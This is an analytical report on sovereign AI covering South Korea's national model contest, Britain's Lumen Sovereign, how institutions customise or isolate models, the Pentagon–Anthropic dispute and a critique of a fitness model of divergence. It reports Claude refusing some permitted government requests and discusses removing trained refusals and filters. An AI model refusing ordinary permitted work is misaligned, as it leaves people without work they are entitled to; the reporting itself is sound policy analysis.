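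Naver's entry, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, used a vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into numbers a language model can process. AJP reports that the encoder's weights had a cosine similarity of 99.5% with those of the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL. Most weights in an encoder start as random numbers around zero, so two encoders trained separately would score near 0. Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder but said it had comparable technology of its own, had chosen Qwen's for compatibility, and could replace it at any time.

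Critics also accused Upstage of using Zhipu's inference code and SK Telecom of using DeepSeek's. Inference code runs a finished model and contains none of what the model has learned. Both companies pointed this out, and the licences allowed the reuse as long as the companies gave credit.

### How the ministry ruled

The ministry announced its decision on 15 January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) describes the technical, policy and ethical standards the ministry applied. The technical standard required a team to train its model from scratch with an architecture, data and learning process it had developed itself, although it could use open-source tools. Under the policy standard, no outside licence could limit Korean control of the model. The ethical standard required openness about sources and respect for open-source licences.

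Naver failed the technical part, although The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation... "Independence" to Be Scrutinized Further* confirms that it would have advanced on points alone. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, and NC AI came last and was eliminated on its score. Upstage and SK Telecom lost credit with some evaluators for not properly acknowledging open-source work, but the experts considered this an ethical shortcoming that did not affect whether the models were independent.

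Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* gives the ministry's reasoning in a translated transcript of the briefing. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that the teams should do the training themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience". He said that using an outside encoder was common, but that Naver had kept the encoder's weights frozen, without further training.

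Ryu's answers left unclear whether a team could start from another model's weights. At one point he required a team to initialise the weights and then train them, which would rule out any inherited weights. But his emphasis on the frozen encoder suggests that Naver might have passed if it had trained Alibaba's encoder further. The encoder would still have descended from Qwen, because it would have started from Qwen's weights. The ministry promised more specific standards for the second round, with scores that depended on how much of the training a team had done itself.

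Whether Naver had fair warning is also disputed. Kan and colleagues write that the government was unclear about what teams could borrow and settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. According to the Asia Business Daily, the government replied that the guidelines contained relevant examples, that officials had explained the term at information sessions, and that, as far as Ryu knew, Naver had never asked about encoders. The published wording supports Naver on one point, since it excluded fine-tuned foreign models but did not cover domestic models with one foreign part.

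A more basic disagreement was over whether descent should matter at all. Digital Today's *‘From scratch’ debate shakes Korea’s sovereign AI foundation model project* quotes Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University, who thinks a team need not start from scratch if it has the legal right to modify and operate a model independently. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University considered the ruling predictable, because the government wanted models for national infrastructure and could not accept a risk of technological dependence. Alibaba had released the encoder under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone keep using and altering it, so it is hard to see how the company could have withdrawn it from Naver. The stronger reason for the rule is that a team that borrows an encoder does not learn to make one, and the project was partly meant to build that skill.

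The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* reports that none of the five finalists, including the teams that passed, presented an entirely independent design. In the Korean contest, "from scratch" therefore came to mean training new weights for designs that borrowed a good deal from published foreign work.

### The second round

Because two teams had been eliminated instead of one, the ministry held a supplementary competition and admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that Motif developed its own architecture, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and kernels (small programs that run calculations on a chip). Motif's entry was therefore exceptionally independent by the standard that had eliminated Naver.

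Motif 3 also scored highest of the four remaining models on the Intelligence Index, for which the company Artificial Analysis runs many published tests and combines the results. It scored 47, about ten points more than Upstage's model in second place. On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage.

The scoring system explains part of this. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, and that Motif received 11.9 of those 25. The ministry evidently multiplied the index score by a quarter, so a ten-point lead on the index, which Kan and colleagues regard as a step change in capability, added only 2.5 points to the contest score. Motif could lose that many points in other parts of the evaluation, and it came last in both the expert review and the user tests.

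Kan and colleagues criticise both assessments. The user tests were not blind, so people may have favoured famous companies, and the experts graded future plans and wider impact, where a conglomerate has an obvious advantage. They also heard that reviewers feared Motif's technology might go abroad through its foreign investors, even though the contest required every team to publish its work. Their criticism of the method is fair, but it does not prove the result wrong, because developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests, and a government choosing a model for public services has reason to ask users what they think of it.

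The ministry may be losing confidence in the format. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026) reports that officials have doubts about spreading chips over several teams and may switch to a single large model. Naver returned to state-backed AI in September, when its consortium won a government project to develop a sovereign cybersecurity model. The state plans to provide up to 256 Nvidia chips for the project, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

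### Lumen Sovereign and the £500 million

Cosine, a British start-up, announced Lumen Sovereign in June 2026 as "Britain's first fully sovereign frontier AI model". Its partners include BT, HSBC and BAE Systems. Both the model's funding and its lineage are complicated.

The UK's Sovereign AI fund awarded Cosine 500,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips on which most developers train models. The GPUs are in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and Startups Magazine values the award at "millions of pounds". The fund's *Backing British AI Startups* offers investments of £1 million to £10 million and up to a million GPU hours. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* describes Cosine's model as backed by £500 million in government funding, but that is the size of the whole fund, which invests in many companies. The confusion probably began with Cosine's own announcement,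 which accurately calls the model "backed by the UK Government’s £500m Sovereign AI programme" but is easy to misread. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer pledged £400 million for sovereign computing at the time, but that money was not for Cosine either.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so Cosine's award equals less than four days' use of the whole machine. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours, more than five times Cosine's award, on broadly comparable Nvidia chips for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that UK-LLM, a research project on models for Welsh and other UK languages, has already used over half a million GPU-hours to study how far models generalise from their training data.

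This small budget makes the claims that Cosine will build Lumen from scratch look doubtful. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* makes this claim, and Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) likewise reports that the company will not adapt an existing open-source checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model's weights).

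The technical plan in Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) suggests that the company will start from an already trained model. Cosine intends to take a "known-good" mixture-of-experts architecture, "upcycle" it to a larger size and apply "continual pre-training". Upcycling normally means copying a trained model's weights into a bigger model, for example by duplicating its experts, and then training the copies until they specialise. "Architecture" could refer to a design without its weights, but continual pre-training requires earlier pre-training, and the plan also includes "instruction recovery", which makes sense only if the starting model could already follow instructions.

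Lumen Sovereign was therefore probably built from an earlier model, which might be Cosine's own or somebody else's open-weight model. Cosine does not name it. A British bank could still run the finished model on its own premises with no connection to any foreign company, and that may be all the bank wants. Under the Korean ministry's rule, however, the model would be unlikely to qualify.

### The gap in size, money and capability

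Size is the easiest gap to close. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* that SK Telecom enlarged its model from 519 billion parameters to 688 billion between the two rounds of the Korean contest. It is now slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot make the size comparison governments would most like to see. Governments would learn little from it anyway, since Motif 3 is less than half as large as SK Telecom's A.X K2 and scored well above it.

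Independent scores are more informative, and the Korean ones are the most complete. 이 reports the ministry's comparison in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. In January 2026, the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-5.2, scored 51, and the best Korean model scored 32. In August, the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, and the best Korean model, Motif 3, scored 47. The ministry presented the narrowing of the gap from 19 points to 16 as progress.

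But the ministry had just eliminated the team whose model scored 47. Upstage's model scored about 37, so the teams that still have state support are some 26 points behind the frontier. If the scores from the two months are comparable, the gap between the frontier and the models South Korea has chosen to fund grew over those seven months.

South Korea is nevertheless ahead of most others. All four of its models scored at least 31, and the ministry noted that this put them above the main European and Canadian models. Most of the other national models in the table are smaller and older. The largest version of Apertus, whose developers published its training data and methods as well as its weights, has 70 billion parameters, and EKA-1 and ALIA-40B are smaller. These models may serve their languages well, but they can't be expected to replace a frontier model for difficult programming or security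 work.

Budgets vary widely. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium developing open models for the languages of the European Union, began in February 2025 with €37.4 million for about 20 organisations, less than South Korea spent on data for the first round of its contest. Kan and colleagues call South Korea's whole budget of $350 million a "rounding error" next to what American laboratories spend, and note that one American start-up, Thinking Machines, raised $2 billion in its first funding round.

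Kan and colleagues nonetheless conclude from Motif 3 that any large country could afford to build such a model. All the computing for it, including experiments, cost about $15 million, and it beat the best American open-weight models of the day. But the estimate excludes salaries and data, and Motif had help. It used 768 Nvidia B200 chips, which exactly matches the level of state support for the contest in the first half of 2026.

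Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that a country without its own frontier model is at the mercy of those that have one if frontier models bring a decisive economic and military advantage and Washington is an unreliable supplier. Anything short of real competition would then be "sovereignty theatre". Leicht has questioned these conditions himself, and he still considers access deals and mutual dependence the best option for middle powers, but he thinks the evidence for the worst case keeps growing.

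The two arguments concern different goals. Motif's result shows that a small team can come close to the best open-weight models for a modest sum, which is enough for a country that wants a capable model nobody can switch off. But Motif's model was still 16 points behind the frontier in August, and by Kan and colleagues' own rule of thumb, ten points separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Fable 5. A country that needs the best system, perhaps for cyber defence, cannot get it for $15 million.

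### What from-scratch models still import

Every training chip named in the table is an American design. Nvidia supplied most of them, and Google and Cerebras supplied the rest. A developer that creates a new lineage of models may still need American permission to train the next one.

ZenteiQ's experience in India illustrates how little choice developers have. It trained its Dhīr models on Google's TPUs because Nvidia-style GPUs were scarce and would have taken another three or four months to get. ZenteiQ's Sashikumar Ganesan considers TPUs just as good, so the switch may not have reduced the models' quality, but it replaced one American supplier with another.

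Cosine received computing hours on Nvidia's GH200 chips, although it promises "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure". Britain is trying to develop an alternative, and in November 2026 the Sovereign AI fund invested in Fractile, a British designer of AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

South Korea has gone further with domestic chips, at least for running models. *‘국가대표 AI’ 새달 2차 평가… 승부처는 에이전트 능력·운영 효율* (민, 2026) describes a demonstration by the Korean company Rebellions, which ran the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 on a single server of its own processors and answered several users at once. Upstage works with FuriosaAI, another Korean chip designer. Training is much more demanding because thousands of chips must exchange results continually for weeks. For training, Kan and colleagues judge both chip companies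 well behind Nvidia in scale, software and availability.

South Korea's investment plans will deepen its reliance on Nvidia for now. NAVER, Brookfield and NVIDIA's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory* (2026) announces an expansion of Naver's "sovereign AI factory" from 55 to 200 megawatts, all of it on an Nvidia platform. South Korea has some leverage over Nvidia, more than most other countries that buy its chips, because SK Hynix is one of the company's most important memory suppliers.

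Nvidia has a commercial reason to promote national models. Kan and colleagues point out that a few very large American customers buy a growing share of its chips, and that most of them are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. Governments and national laboratories are new customers with no such plans, or none close to succeeding. Free models such as Nemotron make Nvidia's chips more useful to these customers.

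National programmes also import software, though this is less visible. Most developers write their training programs in PyTorch, which began at Meta, and run them on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. PyTorch is open source, so no company can withdraw existing copies. CUDA belongs to Nvidia and works only with its hardware, so a team that changes chip suppliers has to rewrite or replace part of its software. Motif reduced its reliance on outside code by writing its own kernels, but it still trained Motif 3 on Nvidia's chips.

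Chinese developers have the same problem, even though they have domestic chips and software. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has claimed that Moonshot used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Kimi K3, either smuggled into China or reached remotely in Thailand. His government wants to restrict such access, and no one has independently confirmed the claim. If it is true, one of China's best models was built with the same kind of chips as South Korea's.

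A cutoff in chip sales takes effect more slowly than the withdrawal of a hosted model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers lost the model at once, whereas chips already in Korean data centres would keep working if Washington banned further sales. With some optimisation, Upstage can run Solar Open 2 on two Nvidia H200s. To develop their next models, Upstage and the other two teams are relying on an increase in state support to about 1,000 B200s. A ban on new chips would therefore let South Korea keep its current models but make them progressively harder to replace.

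## How do armies, ministries and firms get models of their own?

Few institutions train a model from scratch. An army, ministry or bank usually takes someone else's model and changes the rules for using it, its weights, or the computers it runs on. Only changing the weights produces a different model, but users often can't tell what has changed. If a ministry's chatbot starts answering questions it used to refuse, the cause may be a looser filter, new instructions or further training.

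This distinction became a legal question in 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier because of the limits the company set on Claude. Two federal courts had to consider what those limits were and how they could affect a military operation.

### Five ways to depart from the public version

The smallest change is a separate set of usage rules. A developer's usage policy lists what customers promise not to do, and an important customer can negotiate a shorter list without any change to the model. Judge Rita Lin describes such an arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous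 warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Lin found that this policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

Permission to use a model doesn't help much if the model still refuses requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public-health agency. A refusal can come from a filter that screens requests or from the model's own training. Engineers can switch off a filter without changing the model's weights, but to remove a trained refusal they generally have to train the model further. Anthropic solved the problem with its partners and the government, though Lin does not explain whether they changed a filter or the model itself.

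Anthropic has supplied national-security customers with a variant called Claude Gov since March 2025. The commercial version runs with safeguards that can intervene when they detect activity Anthropic considers harmful, whereas Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor cannot affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The weights probably differ too, because Lin calls the Claude Gov models specially tailored and attributes the health agency's refusals to its use of the general version. It is unclear from her account how much training separates the two.

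An institution can fine-tune an existing model on its closed records, which changes the model's weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, by fine-tuning one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the weights were already public. Reuters relied on a research paper, which is evidence that the researchers built the system but not that the army deployed it. People can sometimes extract training text from a finished model, so a model trained on secret records may have to stay as secret as the records.

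Running a model on an isolated network does not change its weights. The developer gives the customer a copy, and the customer runs it on computers with no connection to the developer. Claude runs this way on the Pentagon's national-security systems, where Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or read the prompts. The copy does not learn from its users either, so it diverges from the public version only if the public version changes. France has sought the same arrangement with a domestic supplier. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that lets French forces use the company's models on French infrastructure. The supplier's nationality affects who can interrupt future deliveries, but it does not by itself make the army's copy any different from the one Mistral sells to a bank.

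Training from scratch replaces all the weights, and institutions rarely attempt it alone. Cosine's Lumen Sovereign is the closest example, although it will probably start from an existing model. Its partners, including HSBC and BAE Systems, can influence the project without training anything, by telling the developer what the model must do and where it must run. techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, an article about Cosine's partnership with the technology company Telefónica Tech, describes similar work in finding uses for the model, understanding deployment constraints and setting up governance. The article is promotional, but it still advises departments to reserve sovereign models for sensitive work and use them alongside commercial ones.

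| Route | Change in the weights | Change around the model | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate usage rules | None | The contract permits more uses | Anthropic's policy for military users |
| Altered refusals | Further training, unless a filter caused the refusals | Weaker filters, or none | Claude Gov |
| Fine-tuning on closed records | Further training on the institution's data | Tighter control over who may use the model | ChatBIT |
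| Isolated network | None | No connection to the developer | Claude on national-security systems |
| Training from scratch | All the weights are new | The institution or its contractor chooses the rules and computers | Lumen Sovereign, as advertised |

An institution can combine several routes. The Pentagon had a tailored model under special rules on isolated systems but still concluded that it lacked control.

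### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Until late 2025 the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits. Its security agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The policy for military users contained both prohibitions throughout.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human choosing the target.

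Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, debated the limits by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law was too weak. Better technology might remove the first objection, but it would strengthen the second, because a more capable model can surveil more people.

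Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael later told the court that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a military software supplier about Claude's part in an overseas operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, says that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin found no record of what the executive was worried about or of any attempt to stop the use of Claude. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

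On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the military to use and essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

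The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to apply the label. He also forbade any company doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute permitted this second ban.

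Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him that "we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Civilian agencies had already begun to comply. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, cut off Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the label, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

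The government soon resumed dealing with Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials discussed the company's new Mythos model with Amodei, and news organisations reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. LBC reports that Anthropic's relations with parts of the government were improving when the June export order forced it to suspend its newest models.

### Two courts and two statutes

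Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system, while Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" the technology.

In California, Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that arguing openly over a contract does not make a company a saboteur.

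The government's technical case had weakened by then. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and the government did not rebut it. By late March, Michael was warning instead that Anthropic might deliver a new version with hidden changes. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it.

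In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

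Judge Gregory Katsas based the majority opinion on Claude's training. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his finding that, by its own admission, Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to keep it from certain tasks. Katsas considered this manipulation under section 4713, even though he accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble. He saw no conflict with Lin's ruling because the statute she applied requires a bad motive, unlike section 4713.

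Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's news report *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), which is sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

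Lin and Katsas were partly describing different things. The two limits in dispute were promises in a contract, which cannot make a model fail during an operation the way a trained refusal can. PJ Media describes evidence in the appeal that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Those tasks are not autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, and Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of this work. The majority's concern about reliability is therefore reasonable for refusals trained into the model, but much less convincing for the two contractual limits, unless Anthropic also trains Claude to enforce them.

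For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other agencies can still buy it. Even the label that Lin struck down was narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports the Justice Department's assurance that the label would not stop a contractor from using a generally licensed Claude to write software for a national-security system.

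Neither case is necessarily over. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, if necessary before all the court's judges. Its main argument, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, is that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are limited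 evidence for a forecast.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's argument is about authority. In April, according to MeriTalk, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out Anthropic's management. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, adds a practical argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

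Anthropic did not claim a right to direct military operations. Amodei acknowledged that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that the company knew how its models fail and should not sell them for work they could not do safely. This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer is the right party to state its product's limits, such as how much weight an aircraft wing can bear. The argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic did raise a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection concerned what a democratic government should be allowed to do, and a company has no special expertise in that. Still, the gap it pointed to in the law may be real, and the department was not a neutral judge of whether the law was adequate,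 because it wanted the wider powers.

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms justified a national-security label. The government argued that ordinary procurement powers would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor and its model was part of another company's product. That concern is legitimate, because a commander may not know which model a contractor's software depends on. But Lin noted that Michael had never mentioned it in his memorandum and that existing rules already restrict subcontractors. She also found no sign that the department had considered milder measures, as section 3252 requires.

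The dispute suggests that a domestic supplier does not guarantee control. Anthropic is an American company and the Pentagon ran Claude on systems the company could not reach, yet officials still believed they were at its mercy. They could not change the model's refusals themselves or produce its successor. A French ministry that relies on Mistral would have the same problem unless its contract provided the weights and the right to retrain them, and it had people who could do the work.

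### Does a variant become a lineage?

A tailored model begins as a branch of the vendor's line. It becomes a lineage of its own if its successor is built from it rather than from the vendor's newer general model. Lin records that Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and must train a complete replacement. If Anthropic makes each new Claude Gov from its latest general model, the old branch ends at every release and a new one begins. Changes in the public line then reach the military version with each delivery, but nothing the military does with its copy passes back to the public line.

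Some traits could survive such a replacement. Suppose an intelligence agency fine-tunes a model on its own reports, then fine-tunes the next release on the same reports. The second model may resemble the first in its vocabulary and judgements, but those traits would come from the reports, not from the earlier model. If the agency instead trained the new model on the old one's answers, that would be distillation, and the new model would be a descendant of the old one.

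An institution that maintains its own branch builds on an ageing base while public models improve, so it has a strong reason to start again from a newer one, as AI Singapore did with SEA-LION. A branch is more likely to last when the institution cannot replace its model or would rather not, for instance if the vendor cuts off supply, or if checking a new model for secret work takes so long that the institution prefers to keep training the one it trusts. Open weights make such a branch easier to keep. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic might have produced a lasting branch if the department had kept Claude and trained it further, but it ordered the model's removal.

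The best evidence that an institution has its own lineage would be a record of which weights each new version started from. Contracts would also help, since an institution that isn't allowed to keep or retrain a model can't found a lineage with it. Where both are secret, repeated tests offer a weaker clue. The Pentagon already compares each new Claude model with baselines, using prompts that imitate real work. If the gap between the government and commercial versions kept widening over several releases, the government version would probably be inheriting its own earlier changes. A steady gap would suggest that Anthropic was tailoring each new model in the same way, though a separate lineage that changed slowly could produce the same result.

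## Does it follow from different requirements that models must diverge?

Banks, armies, start-ups and governments want different things from a model. Baciak and colleagues argue that these differences are enough to split AI into separate lineages, and call sovereign AI "a mathematical necessity". If they are right, export controls and procurement disputes could only hasten or delay the split.

Two of the three authors, Baciak and Cellucci, work at Ekta, and the third, Falkowski, is at Georgetown University. Ekta's platform includes a component for training domain-specific models, according to Verdantix, so the company would benefit if customers accepted this conclusion. Anyone can check the mathematics, so this commercial interest matters most where the three offer numbers without data.

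### The fitness model

Baciak and colleagues give every AI system four scores between 0 and 1. Capability (C) measures how well the system performs tasks compared with the current frontier. Trust (T) combines how easily people can audit the system, how far its behaviour stays within known bounds, and how well its safety has been verified. Affordability (A) falls as the cost per query rises. Sovereign compliance (Σ) covers where data are stored, how well the system handles local languages, and whether it fits local regulation.

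A system's fitness is a weighted sum of the four:

F(θ, ε) = w_C · C(θ) + w_T · T(θ, ε) + w_A · A(θ) + w_Σ · Σ(θ, ε)

Here θ is the system's configuration, ε is the environment where somebody uses it, and the weights add up to 1. Each environment has its own weights. For example, Baciak and colleagues suggest that a regulated financial institution in the EU might give trust a weight of 0.35 and compliance 0.30, while a Silicon Valley start-up might give capability 0.45 and affordability 0.30.

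In *The Quantization Trap*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored compressed models on trust, economic efficiency and energy use. Baciak and colleagues adapted their formula by adding compliance and letting the weight of each factor vary from place to place.

Write θ*(ε) for the fittest system in environment ε. Proposition 1 states that if two environments have sufficiently different weights, then

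‖θ*(ε₁) − θ*(ε₂)‖ ≥ κ · ‖w(ε₁) − w(ε₂)‖, with κ > 0

The double bars stand for distance, and κ is a constant that depends on how sharply fitness falls from its peak. In words, the more the requirements of two environments differ, the more their best systems must differ. If the EU prioritizes auditability and data, and China prioritizes capability and alignment with the state, the two need different models.

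Baciak and colleagues refer readers to a companion paper for the derivations, but *The Institutional Scaling Law* (Baciak and Cellucci, 2026) restates the inequality without proving it.

### A bank and a start-up choose a model

An example with made-up scores shows how the argument works. The bank and the start-up have the weights quoted above and plausible values for the others.

| | Capability | Trust | Affordability | Compliance | Bank's total | Start-up's total |
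|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's weights | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 | | |
| Start-up's weights | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| Foreign frontier model | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.515 | 0.703 |
| Small local model | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.745 | 0.630 |
| Foreign open-weight model, hosted locally | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.776 | 0.784 |

For instance, the bank's total for the frontier model is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.515.

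If only the first two models exist, the bank picks the local one and the start-up picks the foreign frontier model, as Proposition 1 predicts. But if the open-weight model is also available, both customers pick it. It is less capable than the frontier model and less compliant than the local one, but it has no serious weakness.

This outcome depends on the scores. If the open-weight model's compliance fell below about 0.70, the bank would go back to the local model, and if its capability fell below 0.70, the start-up would go back to the frontier model. So whether different requirements lead to different choices depends on which models are available.

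### Problems with Proposition 1

The example contradicts the inequality. The distance between the two sets of weights is about 0.41, but the distance between the two best systems is zero because they are the same system. Proposition 1 would then require 0 ≥ 0.41κ, which is impossible for any positive κ. Making the weights more different would not always lead to different best systems, because a system with the highest score on all four measures would be best under any weights.

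The proposition is more plausible if developers can adjust a system continuously, since a small change in weights then usually moves the optimum a little, but it still needs conditions that Baciak and colleagues do not state. Because the four weights add up to 1, three of them can vary independently. If customers can choose only a model's size, some changes in the weights must cancel out. For instance, a customer who comes to care more about both trust, which on this theory favours a smaller model, and capability, which favours a larger one, may want the same size as before. For the inequality to hold in general, customers need at least as many independent choices as there are independent weights.

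A weighted sum also lets a high score on one requirement make up for a low score on any other. Han and colleagues warn that adding scores can let good efficiency hide a catastrophic failure, and suggest multiplying them in safety-critical uses. *Rethinking Autonomy in the Age of Global Interdependence* (2025), a rival formal model of sovereign AI, treats data and computing power as complements, so control over models is hard to achieve if either lags. In the example, raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives the same winner.

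A legal minimum could force customers to use different models even when their preferences are similar. If a regulator requires a compliance score of at least 0.85, the bank can no longer use the open-weight model and has to take the local one, no matter how much better the open-weight model is at everything else. Baciak and colleagues mention that regulators impose trust thresholds, but their formula contains none, and adding them would help their case.

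Even if models do diverge, the split may not be national. The two customers in the example differ in industry as well as country. A bank in Frankfurt probably has more in common with a bank in New York than with a games studio in Frankfurt. If so, the argument implies specialised models for banking and for games, each sold across borders.

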